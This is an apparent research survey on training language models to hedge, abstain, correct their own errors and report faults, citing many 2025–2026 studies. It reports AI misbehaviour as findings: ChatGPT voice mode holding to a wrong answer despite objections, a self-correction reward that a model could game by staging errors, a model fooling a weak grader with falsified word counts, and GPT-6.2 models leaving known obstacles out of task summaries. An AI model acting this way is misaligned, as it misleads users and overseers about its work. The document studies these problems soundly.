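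A larger model gave more impressive results. Arora and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with five levels of caution, each with its own instruction in the prompt. On AIME, an American mathematics competition, the most cautious instruction cut errors from 79.1% to 8.9%, while right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. For anyone who has to check the answers, that drop in errors is well worth the few right answers lost. But the model still answered too often. The reward for that level made answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right was above 80%, yet at most about two-thirds of the remaining answers were right.

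When the trained model abstained, it often gave a reason in its working, such as a missing technique or a discrepancy it had found, followed by "I don't know". In the reasoning models that Kirichenko and colleagues tested, by contrast, doubts in the working were often missing from the final answer. The cautious instruction also worked on *AbstentionBench*, where the model scored 0.677 on a combined measure of how often and how appropriately it abstained, compared with 0.590 for a standard assistant of the same size.

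Che and colleagues instead recommend training the model to answer every question and state its confidence, using a squared-error penalty plus a reward for correctness, and letting a program decide when to abstain. The model can't stop answering during training because abstaining isn't one of its options. However, Arora and colleagues found that GracefulRL gave more right answers and fewer errors on mathematics than RLCR with a threshold, and Mohamadi and colleagues also report that direct training did better than an RLCR-style model once errors carried a penalty. Both groups were testing their own method against a rival's, so the comparison needs an independent test. For a developer who can't afford several failed training runs, training the model to report its confidence is the safer choice.

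### A selector instead of training

The strongest objection to all these methods is that a developer may not need to train a model to abstain. A separate component called a selector, which scores a finished answer and decides whether to show it, can achieve much of the same effect. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared TruthRL with selectors applied to the same models before TruthRL training. They adjusted each selector until it showed answers to the same share of questions as the TruthRL model did.

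They then calculated the share of each method's declined questions that the original model would have got wrong. Across three models and three sets of factual questions, this share averaged 84.64% for the best selector and 84.29% for TruthRL. The best selector used semantic entropy, which treats a wide spread of meanings among repeated answers as a sign of doubt. The choice of selector matters, because a simpler one based on the probability of a single answer reached only 59.47%.

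TruthRL still made fewer errors at the same coverage, because training had also improved its answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues separate the two effects with a formula:

selective risk = r / c − A − D × (1 − c) / c

Here r is the share of questions the original model gets wrong, and c is coverage. A is the net share of answered questions that training corrected, and D is the share of declined questions that the original model gets wrong. A selector never changes an answer, so its A is zero. TruthRL's A averaged 5.07%.

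Suppose the original model gets half of 100 questions wrong, and both methods answer 60. With D at 84.64%, the selector withholds about 34 of the 50 wrong answers, so about 16 of the 60 answers it shows are wrong, a selective risk of 26.9%. TruthRL also withholds about 34, but it corrects about three of the remaining 16, which lowers its selective risk to 22.1%.

If the advantage comes from better answers, a developer can train for accuracy alone and then add a selector that decides when the model should answer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tried this with a probe that reads the model's internal activity. When both methods answered the same share of questions, the error rate on those answers averaged 1.5 percentage points lower with the probe than with TruthRL, and the probe did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. The error rate was also 8.1 points lower than with fine-tuning on "I don't know"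 targets, and 9.4 points lower than with *UCPO*, a reinforcement learning method that compares answers and abstentions separately. Accuracy training often weakened the model's confidence signals, as in Damani and colleagues' experiment, so Zhang, Wang and colleagues had to refit the probe afterwards.

The selector's 17-to-10 record against TruthRL is closer to a tie than a clear win, but the selector is easier to adjust. A developer can change its cut-off in a moment, whereas Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that TruthRL's coverage barely changed even when they retrained it with different points for abstaining. Wei and colleagues had seen abstention rise by 18 percentage points after a similar change, so how much control retraining gives may depend on the model and the questions.

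A selector can also come with a statistical guarantee. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, set the cut-off using questions with known answers. One of their two methods adds a safety margin to the observed error rate:

upper limit = observed error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

In this formula, n is the number of answers that pass the cut-off, and δ is the accepted chance that the true error rate exceeds the limit. If 25 of 500 passing answers are wrong, the observed error rate is 5%. With δ at 5%, the margin is about 5.5 points, so the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 10.5%. Trying several cut-offs requires a wider margin. The guarantee holds only if the model stays the same and future questions resemble those used to set the cut-off.

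Selectors have drawbacks too. Semantic entropy needs several answers to every question and a probe needs access to the model's internals, whereas a trained model can abstain in a single reply. The comparison also covered only short factual questions, where the choice is whether to show an answer. Arora and colleagues trained another model to play Minesweeper, in which one careless move ends the game. When the model earned half a point for avoiding mines without finishing, it completed 77.4% of the puzzles, compared with 67.4% when only finishing earned points, and it hit a mine in 6.0% instead of 17.0%. A selector that judged finished games could not have prevented the careless moves.

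More importantly for the reader, a selector doesn't change the model's wording. If it withholds "The treaty dates from 1874", the program can show "I don't know" instead, but the model hasn't learned to say so. If the date is wrong but the sentence passes the cut-off, the reader still sees it stated flatly. The selector also can't make the model ask which treaty the user means or say that it is sure of the decade but not the year. A developer could use the selector's score to add a hedge, much as Liu and colleagues turn confidence scores into words. This would give the reader a useful warning without abstention training, provided the score was reliable for that question.

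## Training a model to notice and admit its mistakes

Hedges, abstentions and selectors act before the user has an answer, and some wrong answers always get past them. The model can still correct itself afterwards, on its own or when the user objects. Landymore (2026), in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User*, describes a conversation in which ChatGPT did not correct itself in either way. In September 2026 a content creator known as Husk asked ChatGPT's voice mode how many times the letter e appears in "seventeen". It answered three. It then spelled the word aloud, including all four e's, and repeated that there were three. Husk kept objecting until ChatGPT said "Alright" and fell silent. When Husk asked whether it now agreed, it said no and repeated that the answer was three.

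ChatGPT had also wrongly said that it was running on GPT-6. An OpenAI employee explained that voice mode used an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can pass questions to stronger text models but hadn't done so here. Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models* (2026) had described this routing when the model came out in July. Husk asked why a user's objection didn't trigger the routing, and the employee called that a good point. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Just Can't Beat This TikToker* reported that Husk had asked GPT-Live-1 the same question just after its release and got the answer "two".

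In a 2025 study, Trent Cash, Danny Oppenheimer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University asked people and four chatbots to estimate their own scores before and after tasks such as answering trivia questions, predicting American football results and identifying sketches. *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Bittel's report for the university, says both groups expected to do better than they did, but only the people lowered their estimates afterwards. Cash gives the example of someone who expects 18 right answers, gets 15 and then guesses about 16.

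The chatbots tended, if anything, to become more overconfident. Google's Gemini predicted that it would identify 10.03 of 20 sketches, identified an average of 0.93, and afterwards estimated that it had identified 14.40. Its overestimate grew from about 9 sketches to more than 13. ChatGPT identified 12.5 on the same task, about as many as people did.

All these models are now old, but the researchers collected data over two years and saw overconfidence persist as the companies updated the models. The results also don't show whether the models couldn't recognise their mistakes or could have but didn't.

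### The same mistake in someone else's words

A model's own earlier replies are part of the text it continues, and it can't delete a word of them. Once a reply has wrongly stated that "seventeen" has three e's, the next sentence is likely to agree with it, because writers rarely contradict what they have just written. Muru Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that a model's first false statement often leads to others that fit it.

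*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether models fail to correct themselves because they lack the knowledge or because they don't use it. The test placed the same mistake in either the model's reply or the user's message. In one version, the user asks what 1 + 1 is, and the model's own reply begins "The answer is 3." In the other, the user asks the question and adds that the answer is 3. In the published example, the model doesn't correct the error in its own reply, but when the user makes the same error, it tells them that the answer is 2.

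Tsui calls the difference a blind spot and measures it as:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after the model's own error / accuracy after the user's error)

Accuracy here is how often the model goes on to reach the right answer. If it does so 80% of the time when the error is the user's and 20% when the error is its own, the blind spot is 1 − 20/80, or 75%. A model that did equally well in both cases would have no blind spot, even if it did badly in both.

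The tests used 286 very easy questions, 1,313 school mathematics problems with errors inserted by another model, and 448 harder problems with errors that models had actually made. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that answer without first reasoning at length. Two commercial models, both now old, had smaller blind spots, 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

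Tsui then looked for the cause inside two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their internal activity at the end of an error differed depending on whether the error was in the user's turn or the model's own. Subtracting the average difference while a model processed its own error made it more likely to correct itself. The difference measured on school mathematics also increased self-correction on the other two sets of problems. At the strongest setting, one model sometimes wrote the marker that opens an assistant's turn before making the correction, as if its own words had come from a user. That setting also reduced the model's accuracy on the easiest questions.

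This fits Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' finding that models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own reply. A developer can use this effect without training the model by copying a finished answer into a new conversation and asking about it as though someone else had written it.

The benefit may be small for the mistakes that models make in ordinary use. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest, or they may have failed to use what they knew whether the error appeared as their own or the user's. As Tsui points out, the 64.5% is therefore not an estimate of how many everyday mistakes a model could correct if it tried. Correcting most everyday mistakes probably requires better knowledge or an outside check, such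 as a program that counts letters.

### What "Wait" does

Tsui also found that adding "Wait" after the planted error and letting the model continue reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. "But" and "However" helped less. The table shows how often some of the models reached the right answer after an error in their own reply, compared with versions that reason before answering.

| Model | Nothing added | "Wait" added | Reasoning version |
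|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| Phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |

Adding "Wait" barely changed the internal activity that distinguishes the model's own errors from the user's, so the word seems to work in another way. Tsui suggests that models learn from ordinary text that reconsideration tends to follow words like it.

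Every problem in these tests contained an error, so the results can't show how "Wait" affects right answers, which make up most of a good model's output. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right, and a second look corrects 10% of the wrong answers. That adds one right answer, but the gain disappears if the second look also spoils one of the original 90. A developer could apply the second look only to the answers the model is least sure of. If 12 of the 20 least certain answers are right and 8 are wrong, correcting 10% of the wrong ones gains 0.8 answers on average, and the second look could spoil up to about 7% of the right ones before it did more harm than good.

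When a program adds "Wait" to every answer, readers can't use the word to tell which answers are wrong. The word would be more useful if the model wrote it itself, mainly after mistakes. Early reasoning models became known for interrupting their own working with "Wait" and starting again. Tsui reports that such words were several reasoning models' most common continuation after a planted error, but this doesn't show how often they also appear after correct work. In Kirichenko and colleagues' results, a model trained to write "Wait" also voiced doubts about answerable questions, which is some reason for caution.

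A developer can test whether "Wait" marks real corrections by giving a model equal numbers of right and wrong drafts and letting it continue from each. The developer then measures how much more often the model writes "Wait" after wrong drafts than after right ones, and how often a wrong draft followed by "Wait" ends in the right answer. If the model writes "Wait", repeats its calculation and returns to the same wrong answer, the reader gets a longer reply and may become more confident in the mistake.

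### Training on corrections

Ordinary fine-tuning data contains few corrections, because the people who write the example replies submit finished answers. Tsui counted words such as "Wait", "Hold on" and "Hmm" in several collections of training examples. The typical example contained none in five ordinary collections, but 30 and 170, respectively, in two collections written by reasoning models.

Tsui then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from the collection with a typical count of 30. The blind spot shrank by 76.0% on average. The last two columns show how often the trained model reached the right answer.

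| Problems | Blind spot before | Blind spot after | Right after own error | Right after user's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy questions | 82.9% | 8.8% | 61.9% | 67.8% |
| School mathematics | 97.1% | 34.7% | 36.3% | 55.6% |
| Harder mathematics | 88.9% | 21.2% | 23.2% | 29.5% |

More than 98% of the training examples weren't about mathematics, so the model seems to have learned a general habit of rechecking. But after training, it still recovered from its own error on only about a third of the school problems and a quarter of the harder ones. Its blind spot on the harder problems was fairly small partly because it also failed to correct most of the user's errors.

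Reasoning models had little or no blind spot on average, with some exceptions. One exception, a small model that DeepSeek had trained on 600,000 reasoning examples, corrected 90.6% of the user's errors on the very easy questions but only 46.2% of its own. The Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without reasoning, had a blind spot when Tsui turned reasoning off. A developer who adds correction training should therefore test every mode users will have, including a fast voice mode.

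Another weakness of example corrections is that someone else chose the errors. Reinforcement learning lets a model practise correcting its own. SCoRe, a 2024 method from Google DeepMind that is now mainly of historical interest, had a model answer a question and then try again. The reward for the second attempt included a bonus for improving on the first and a penalty for making it worse.

This kind of reward has a loophole. Suppose a right second attempt earns 1 point, and the change between attempts counts double:

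| First attempt | Second attempt | Points for result | Points for change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 | −2 | −2 |

If training rewards a model for correcting itself, a model that knows the answer gets the most reward by first answering wrongly and then fixing the error. It would look self-critical, but its corrections would be staged. Training therefore also has to keep first attempts from getting worse, which a developer can check by comparing first attempts before and after training.

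### A separate report on what went wrong

Correcting a mistake improves an answer, but training may also reward a model for hiding one, because a reply that looks right to the grader can score as well as one that is right. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to admit such faults in a second output, called a confession.

After the model answers, the researchers instruct it to report which instructions the answer should have followed, whether it followed each one, and any uncertainties or difficult judgements. A separate reward model scores the report only for honesty, and this score does not affect the reward for the answer. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the researchers included this step in a quarter of the training.

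In one of OpenAI's examples, a model was asked to write a letter from a famous chef in sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. It labeled each sentence "(12)" or "(18)", although it had noted in its reasoning that the counts might not be exact. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement.

Keeping the rewards separate means the model loses nothing by admitting a fault. Suppose the false word counts fool the grader and earn the letter a point. If a single reward covered both the letter and the report, the model would lose that point by confessing. With separate rewards, it keeps the point and earns another for the honest report. But the model can then score highest on both by cheating and admitting it, so confessions don't prevent bad behaviour, as OpenAI acknowledges. If developers later penalised answers on the basis of confessions, the model would again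 have a reason to hide its faults.

OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour, and reports that it broke instructions without confessing in an average of 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, not just those where the model broke instructions. The model would have failed to confess about 9% of its violations if it broke instructions half the time, but about 44% if it broke them a tenth of the time. The figure also excludes false confessions, which would waste a reader's time if they were common.

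In another experiment, the researchers deliberately used a weak grader for both the model's answers and its confessions. The model learned to fool the grader with its answers, which appeared to improve while becoming less accurate. Its confessions became more accurate, however, and by the end it confessed to nearly all its violations. OpenAI explains that telling the truth with evidence is usually easier than inventing a coherent story. It also describes the work as a small-scale proof of concept, so a much stronger model might find inventing the story easier.

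When the model failed to confess, it was usually because the instructions were ambiguous or it hadn't realised it had made a mistake. Human self-repair is limited in the same way, since people can only correct mistakes they notice. A confession is therefore much more likely to reveal a shortcut that the model has some record of taking than a wrong date that it has learned as fact.

### Obstacles left out of the report

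Honest reporting matters more when a model works alone for hours and the user reads only a summary at the end. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that both new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses the problem under the heading "Blocker Deception". The card's overview, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), refers to "known obstacles", so the models had not simply failed to notice them.

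An omission of this kind can mislead even if every sentence in the summary is true. Suppose a user asks for a company's total spending from January to June, and the model can't open the file for March. It adds up the other five months and reports the total. The reply contains no hesitant wording, and its only fault is that it doesn't say the total covers five months. Counting hedges would not detect this fault, and neither would checking the arithmetic.

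OpenAI says that instructions added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. Apparently the models can report an obstacle when asked, so the omissions are more a matter of habit than of ability. But the instructions help only in products that include them, so developers who build other products on the same models should add similar ones. They should then test them by removing a necessary file from some tasks and checking whether the final summary mentions that it was missing. They should also run the tasks with all the files in place, because a model that always warned about missing files would be no more useful.

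A confession might also reveal the missing file, since it would list the instruction to add up all six months. That would be worth testing, but users need the information in the summary itself, without having to request a second report.

### When a user objects

A user's objection gives a model a reason to check its answer, whether or not the user is right. GPT-Live-1 ignored several good objections. By contrast, a programmer complains in the essay *LLM friendliness does not entail competency* (2026) that chatbots readily admit they were wrong but never say "I don't know". When one kept giving false answers, the programmer asked whether it simply didn't know, and got another long, flattering reply.

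This is one person's experience, and current models abstain often enough that "never" is too strong. But it illustrates that an admission can be of little use once the user has found the mistake. If a chatbot replies "You're right, I apologise" to every objection, it will also give up correct answers when the user is mistaken. For example, someone who doubts a correct drug dose could talk the model into a wrong one.

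A developer can test this by objecting to right and wrong answers in the same words, without supplying the correct answer. The developer can then treat withdrawing an answer as the cue and calculate AUROC as for hedges, so a model that always withdraws does no better than chance. Rewarding a model just for apologising after an objection would push it towards always withdrawing, so the reward should instead depend on whether its final answer is correct.

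The best response to an objection is often to check the answer again by a different method. For "seventeen", the model could number the letters as it spells the word, run a short program, or pass the question to a stronger model, as Husk proposed. If the check confirms the original answer, the model should keep it and show the working.

### Apology, changed behaviour and distress

When people make a mistake, an apology, some distress and an effort to do better usually go together. A chatbot can show one without the others. ChatGPT could have apologised to Husk and then told the next user that "seventeen" has three e's. OpenAI could retrain the model to count letters correctly without teaching it to apologise. A model can also write as if in distress without correcting the mistake or learning from it.

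In the summer of 2025, users posted conversations in which Google's Gemini failed at programming tasks and then called itself a failure or a disgrace, in one case dozens of times in a row. Logan Kilpatrick of Google described this as a looping bug that the company was working to fix. The repetition did nothing to repair the code, but it is what one would expect from a system that continues its own text, since one line of self-reproach makes another more likely.

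A model's expressions of distress are weak evidence that it feels anything, because models learn from the writing of people who do. Whether a model could feel distress remains an open question, but the answer makes little difference to whether its code works.

In its constitution, a January 2026 document on how its Claude models should think and behave, Anthropic says it wants Claude to care about the consequences of its mistakes, take responsibility for them and try to learn from them, as a mature adult would, but without excessive anxiety or self-punishment. This approach keeps the useful parts of contrition without the display. Claude can learn only in a limited sense, though. Within a conversation, it can recheck its other work for the same error. In later conversations, it will behave differently only if it has some form of memory or Anthropic has trained it further.

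There is a reasonable case for letting a model show some contrition. In speech, "sorry" helps mark a correction, and in a long written reply it can keep a reader from missing one. Someone who has lost an afternoon's work to a bad formula may find a correction without an apology callous. Like embarrassment in people, a short apology also acknowledges that there was a standard to meet.

The case against this training is that a chatbot loses nothing by apologising. Its apology doesn't imply that it will try harder, yet users may trust it as they would a person's embarrassment, and so check the next answer less carefully. Yazan and colleagues' finding that a warm tone made people accept more wrong answers gives this some support. The programmer similarly argues in the essay that people forgive chatbots' mistakes and trust their judgement because they seem friendly. And if human raters like apologies,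 preference training will produce more of them, whether or not the model gets better at finding its mistakes.

The case against elaborate contrition is stronger, but it doesn't rule out a brief apology attached to a specific correction. For the bad formula, a model could write: "I'm sorry, the formula I gave you leaves out the last row. The June total is too low as well, and I've corrected both." The user learns what was wrong and what else it affected. Adding "I feel terrible about this" would give the user nothing to act on, and "It won't happen again" is a promise the model usually can't keep.

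An experiment could test whether even the brief apology does harm. Researchers would show two groups the same wrong answer and the same correction, but only one group's correction would include "I'm sorry". Each group would then see another answer from the model, wrong in half the cases, and have a way to check it. If the people who read the apology checked less often and accepted more errors, developers would have good reason to leave it out.

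## Testing whether the trained behaviour carries over

A model can learn to hedge or abstain on the questions in its training set and still guess confidently when users ask something else. A developer therefore needs to test it on material that differs from the training data in known ways. Changing one thing at a time shows which change stops the trained behaviour from carrying over.

| What changes | Example | What the model must do to pass |
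|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Train on quiz questions, test on search queries | Get positive utility on the new questions |
| Reason for abstaining | Train on unknown facts, test on missing details and false premises | Abstain on the flawed questions and answer sound ones that look similar |
| Threshold or wording | Train at thresholds of 50% and 90%, test at 75% or in new words | Answer less as the threshold rises, and about as often when only the words change |
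| Kind of task | Train on short answers, test on long reports or agent work | Express doubt about the parts that are wrong or unfinished |

In every row, the model must score better than one that always abstains, which gets zero utility, and it must keep answering questions it can answer. Positive utility isn't enough by itself, because a model that gave three right answers to 1,000 questions and abstained on the rest would achieve it but be of little practical use. The developer can set a limit in advance, for example that the trained model may decline at most 5% of the new questions that the original model reliably got right.

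### From quiz questions to search queries

In October 2026, Terven and colleagues published a test of the first kind. They trained versions of Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA and tested them on 2,000 new TriviaQA questions and 500 questions from NQ-Open, a set of queries people typed into Google.

The researchers' most successful approach was a selector, a second copy of the model trained to tell right answers from wrong ones. It learned from the original model's answers to 2,000 training questions, with four answers to each. The researchers used another 500 TriviaQA questions to convert the selector's scores into probabilities. The selector showed an answer only if its probability of being right exceeded the threshold. For comparison, the researchers used a simpler filter, which asked the original model whether its answer was true and calibrated the result on the same 500 questions.

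Averaged over thresholds of 65% and 85%, the selector raised coverage on the new TriviaQA questions from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut selective risk, the share of shown answers that were wrong, from 23.0% to 14.5%. The extra coverage came almost entirely from the stricter 85% threshold, where the filter had shown only two answers out of 2,000. At 65%, coverage barely changed, but selective risk fell from 23.0% to 16.2%.

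Under the researchers' scoring rule, described earlier, a threshold of t gives:

utility = coverage × (1 − selective risk − t)

This is positive only if the share of right answers exceeds the threshold. On NQ-Open it never did:

| Threshold | Method | Coverage | Selective risk | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | Filter | 21.2% | 63.2% | −0.060 |
| 65% | Selector | 14.7% | 45.7% | −0.016 |
| 85% | Filter | 0.2% | 100% | −0.002 |
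| 85% | Selector | 4.3% | 33.8% | −0.008 |

At the lower threshold, the selector's utility was 0.147 × (1 − 0.457 − 0.65), or about −0.016. Only 54.3% of its answers were right, and it needed more than 65% for a positive utility. The selector did better than the filter at this threshold, but a model that always said "I don't know" would have scored zero, which is better than both.

The selector could still rank answers on the new dataset, NQ-Open, where its AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.65 for the filter. It failed because its probabilities were too high for these harder questions, much as Moon's were when moved from TriviaQA to PopQA. Refitting the selector's probabilities on a few hundred NQ-Open questions might have solved much of the problem, but Terven and colleagues kept the TriviaQA conversion to see whether it would transfer.

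Grading also affects the result. The researchers marked an answer right only if it matched a listed answer, which penalises correct answers that are worded differently. One annotator reviewed 150 responses with help from ChatGPT and found that 40 of those marked wrong were right. These corrections raised the selector's average utility on NQ-Open from −0.012 to −0.004, with a margin of error that includes zero. So the selector has not beaten constant abstention on this dataset, but it may not be worse either. Its advantage on TriviaQA hardly changed.

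Terven and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train the model itself to abstain. They compared four versions of the training, running each three times. The original model, given the threshold in its prompt, answered far too often and scored −0.141 on TriviaQA and −0.279 on NQ-Open. All four trained versions did much better, and the best averaged 0.009 on TriviaQA and −0.023 on NQ-Open.

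The differences between the versions were inconclusive. Tying the penalty to the threshold in the prompt, rather than fixing it, raised the TriviaQA score in two runs and lowered it in the third. Three runs and 504 training questions are too few to show that the change is useless. But the twelve reinforcement learning runs took 23.7 hours and the three selector runs took 1.9, so the selector was the better use of time here.

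### Judging whether a passage contains the answer

A model might also carry over to new datasets its judgement of whether a document contains enough information to answer a question. *You Only Pass Once* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of getting this judgement from Qwen2.5-7B. The simplest was to ask the model. Another used a fixed direction, which is the model's average internal activity on passages that contain the answer minus its average on passages that don't. A third method trained a small network that edits the internal activity, and the fourth trained a small set of extra weights. The table shows how often each method was correct, averaged over four datasets, two of which are versions of the same one.

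| Method | Tested on the same dataset | Tested on a different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 71.3% | 71.3% |
| Fixed direction | 82.5% | 80.2% |
| Trained editing network | 84.2% | 67.8% |
| Trained extra weights | 91.2% | 68.9% |

The trained methods did best on familiar data, but on a new dataset they did worse than simply asking the model. The fixed direction, which is the difference between two averages, lost only 2.3 points. The results were similar for three other models. This is probably because training uses anything that separates the two groups in one dataset, including accidental features, while a difference between averages is less able to do so.

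On each new dataset, the researchers set the fixed direction's cut-off at the median score, so it always classified half of the passages as insufficient. This required no labels, but it worked because exactly half of the passages lacked the answer. If only 10 passages in 100 lacked it, the same rule would still reject 50, including at least 40 that contained the answer. The ranking carried over to the new datasets, but a developer would still have to find a suitable cut-off for real users.

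Trained judgements sometimes transfer better than this. On NQ-Open, Terven and colleagues' selector still ranked answers better than the untrained filter, perhaps because both TriviaQA and NQ-Open consist of short factual questions.

### Six reasons to abstain

A model that has learned to say "I don't know" about obscure facts may still accept a question with a false premise. Kirichenko and colleagues built *AbstentionBench* to cover such differences, with 20 datasets representing six reasons to abstain: nobody knows the answer, the question has a false premise, the answer has changed since training, the question is a matter of opinion, the background lacks a necessary detail, or the user's meaning is unclear.

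The datasets also include questions the model should answer. For some of the mathematics and science sets, the researchers kept each original problem and added a copy without the background information. The main measure is recall, which is how often the model abstained when it should have. Precision is the share of its abstentions that were appropriate. A model that always abstained would have perfect recall but poor precision.

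In the original 2025 tests, recall ranged from nearly 100% on one set of questions with no known answer to nearly zero on one set of medical questions. Llama did almost no better with 405 billion parameters than with 8 billion. The 24% average drop after reasoning training, described earlier, also appeared in mathematics and science, even though the training had improved accuracy there. Learning to solve problems therefore did not teach the models to notice when a problem had no solution. But these were early reasoning models, and raising the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 produced mixed results.

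*TIAR* (May 2026) includes scores for three more recent models, though newer ones have since replaced them. The table shows their recall on one dataset for each reason.

| Reason to abstain | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows | 100% | 95.7% | 82.6% |
| Unclear meaning | 100% | 84.3% | 96.1% |
| Matter of opinion | 85.7% | 92.9% | 100% |
| Missing detail | 62.3% | 67.9% | 62.3% |
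| False premise | 55.6% | 59.3% | 66.7% |
| Answer has changed | 73.2% | 35.7% | 19.6% |

All three models missed about a third or more of the questions with missing details or false premises. The low scores in the last row are harder to interpret because the 2025 benchmark counted a question as unanswerable if its answer had changed since the newest model's training, and a later model may have learned the new answer. Gemini 3 abstained least on this dataset and also had the highest accuracy, 81.8%. The samples also seem small, since the percentages for matters of opinion are consistent with as few as 14 questions.

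The same study used five methods to train two 8-billion-parameter models on factual questions alone, then tested them on all six reasons. Depending on the training method, Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 45.6% to 47.0% of the false-premise questions, and Qwen3-8B abstained on 70.5% to 90.2%. The starting model affected these rates more than the training method did.

An average across the benchmark can hide such differences. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) checked the benchmark's labels with four trained models and found that most hit the same ceiling or floor on a given dataset. Faulty labels penalise every model and make good and bad methods look more alike. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) recommends publishing abstention rates for each type of problem. Developers should do that and also read some of the questions on which every model disagrees with the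 label.

Training a model to abstain for one reason might also affect how it abstains for others. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, looked for a connection between the reasons inside Qwen3-4B. They wrote pairs of questions that differed in a single element, such as "Who wrote the novel Pride and Prejudice?" and the same question about an invented title. They calculated directions for ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and harmful requests, using 64 pairs for each.

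Adding one of these directions to the model's activity also affected abstention for the other reasons and could make the model decline more questions it should have answered. A developer who trains a model to admit missing knowledge should therefore check for new refusals elsewhere. Luo, Wang and colleagues tested unanswerable questions and harmful requests separately, because a combined score wouldn't show which behaviour had changed.

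### New thresholds and one extra line

Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, to follow a confidence threshold in the prompt. The training used 2,276 TriviaQA questions and thresholds of 50% and 90%. The target response was an answer if the model's calibrated chance of being right exceeded the threshold, and an abstention otherwise.

The fine-tuned model then answered 31% of 1,000 new questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at 30%, a threshold it had not seen in training. It should have answered more questions at the lower threshold. At 60%, 75% and 90%, it answered 4%, 1% and 0%. At 75% its utility was 0.004, too close to zero to count as better than always abstaining. It also declined about 94% of the questions that the original model had answered correctly with a calibrated confidence above 75%, so it failed both general conditions.

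The model's caution also depended on the prompt's wording. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, the share of questions it answered at the 75% threshold rose from 1% to more than 93%. When the prompt instead stated penalties equivalent to thresholds between 50% and 80%, the model answered 32% to 42% of the questions, and it did not answer fewer as the penalty rose.

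A second version, trained on four thresholds, did better. It answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, and its utility was positive at 40% and 60%, two thresholds it had not been trained on. At 75%, its utility was again about the same as always abstaining. This version also had 50% more training examples, so the extra thresholds may not explain the whole improvement. Asking for a short reply still raised coverage to 93%.

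The mix of training targets may have caused part of the problem. At the 90% threshold, only 3.3% of OLMo's training examples had an answer as the target, and the rest had abstentions. For Qwen2.5-7B the figure was 29.0%, and the same training raised its utility at the unseen 75% threshold from −0.054 to 0.088. This was a single run on 500 questions, but it is a good reason to count the answers and abstentions at each threshold before training.

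Terven and colleagues also tested several thresholds on a smaller set of 200 TriviaQA questions. As the threshold rose from 60% to 95%, the coverage of a model trained by reinforcement learning at three thresholds fell only from 29.8% to 24.5%. The selector's coverage fell from 45.7% to 1.3%, because a program applied the threshold to the selector's probabilities.

A developer can add Moon's extra line to the rewording test described earlier. Other useful variations include the product's own system prompt, a request for a table and a different language.

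### Learning from one unanswerable problem

*AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) reports much broader transfer from much less training. The training used a single problem about the cost of a 36-minute payphone call. The rate drops to 20 cents a minute after the 16th minute, but the earlier rate is missing.

The method uses the model as its own teacher. The model writes 32 replies to the problem without special instructions. A frozen copy then calculates what it would probably have written at each point if told to answer when it could and otherwise abstain. Training moves the model's probabilities towards the copy's. After ten rounds, the model no longer needs the instruction, and nobody has had to label a question or write a reply.

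The researchers tested the result on 340 answerable questions and 404 unanswerable ones, from seven benchmarks covering mathematics, history and graduate-level science. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B. The AUROC is calculated from the published rates, with abstention as the cue that a question is unanswerable.

| Version | Answerable: right | Answerable: declined | Unanswerable: abstained | AUROC |
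|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90.6% | 0.0% | 47.0% | 0.74 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 90.3% | 0.6% | 74.8% | 0.87 |
| Trained on 1,120 problems | 90.0% | 0.9% | 76.7% | 0.88 |
| Trained on the payphone problem | 87.1% | 3.2% | 86.1% | 0.91 |
| Trained on the complete payphone problem | 90.3% | 0.0% | 45.8% | 0.73 |

After training on the one problem, the model made about 158 more correct abstentions than the original model and gave 12 fewer right answers. Compared with the instruction, the training produced 46 more correct abstentions and 11 fewer right answers. The trained model handled 86.6% of the questions correctly, whereas always abstaining would have scored 54.3%. Qwen3-8B improved by a similar amount.

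The last row is a control in which Li and Gu restored the missing rate and trained on the otherwise identical problem. Abstention didn't improve, so the effect came from the missing information rather than from ten rounds of training on a payphone problem.

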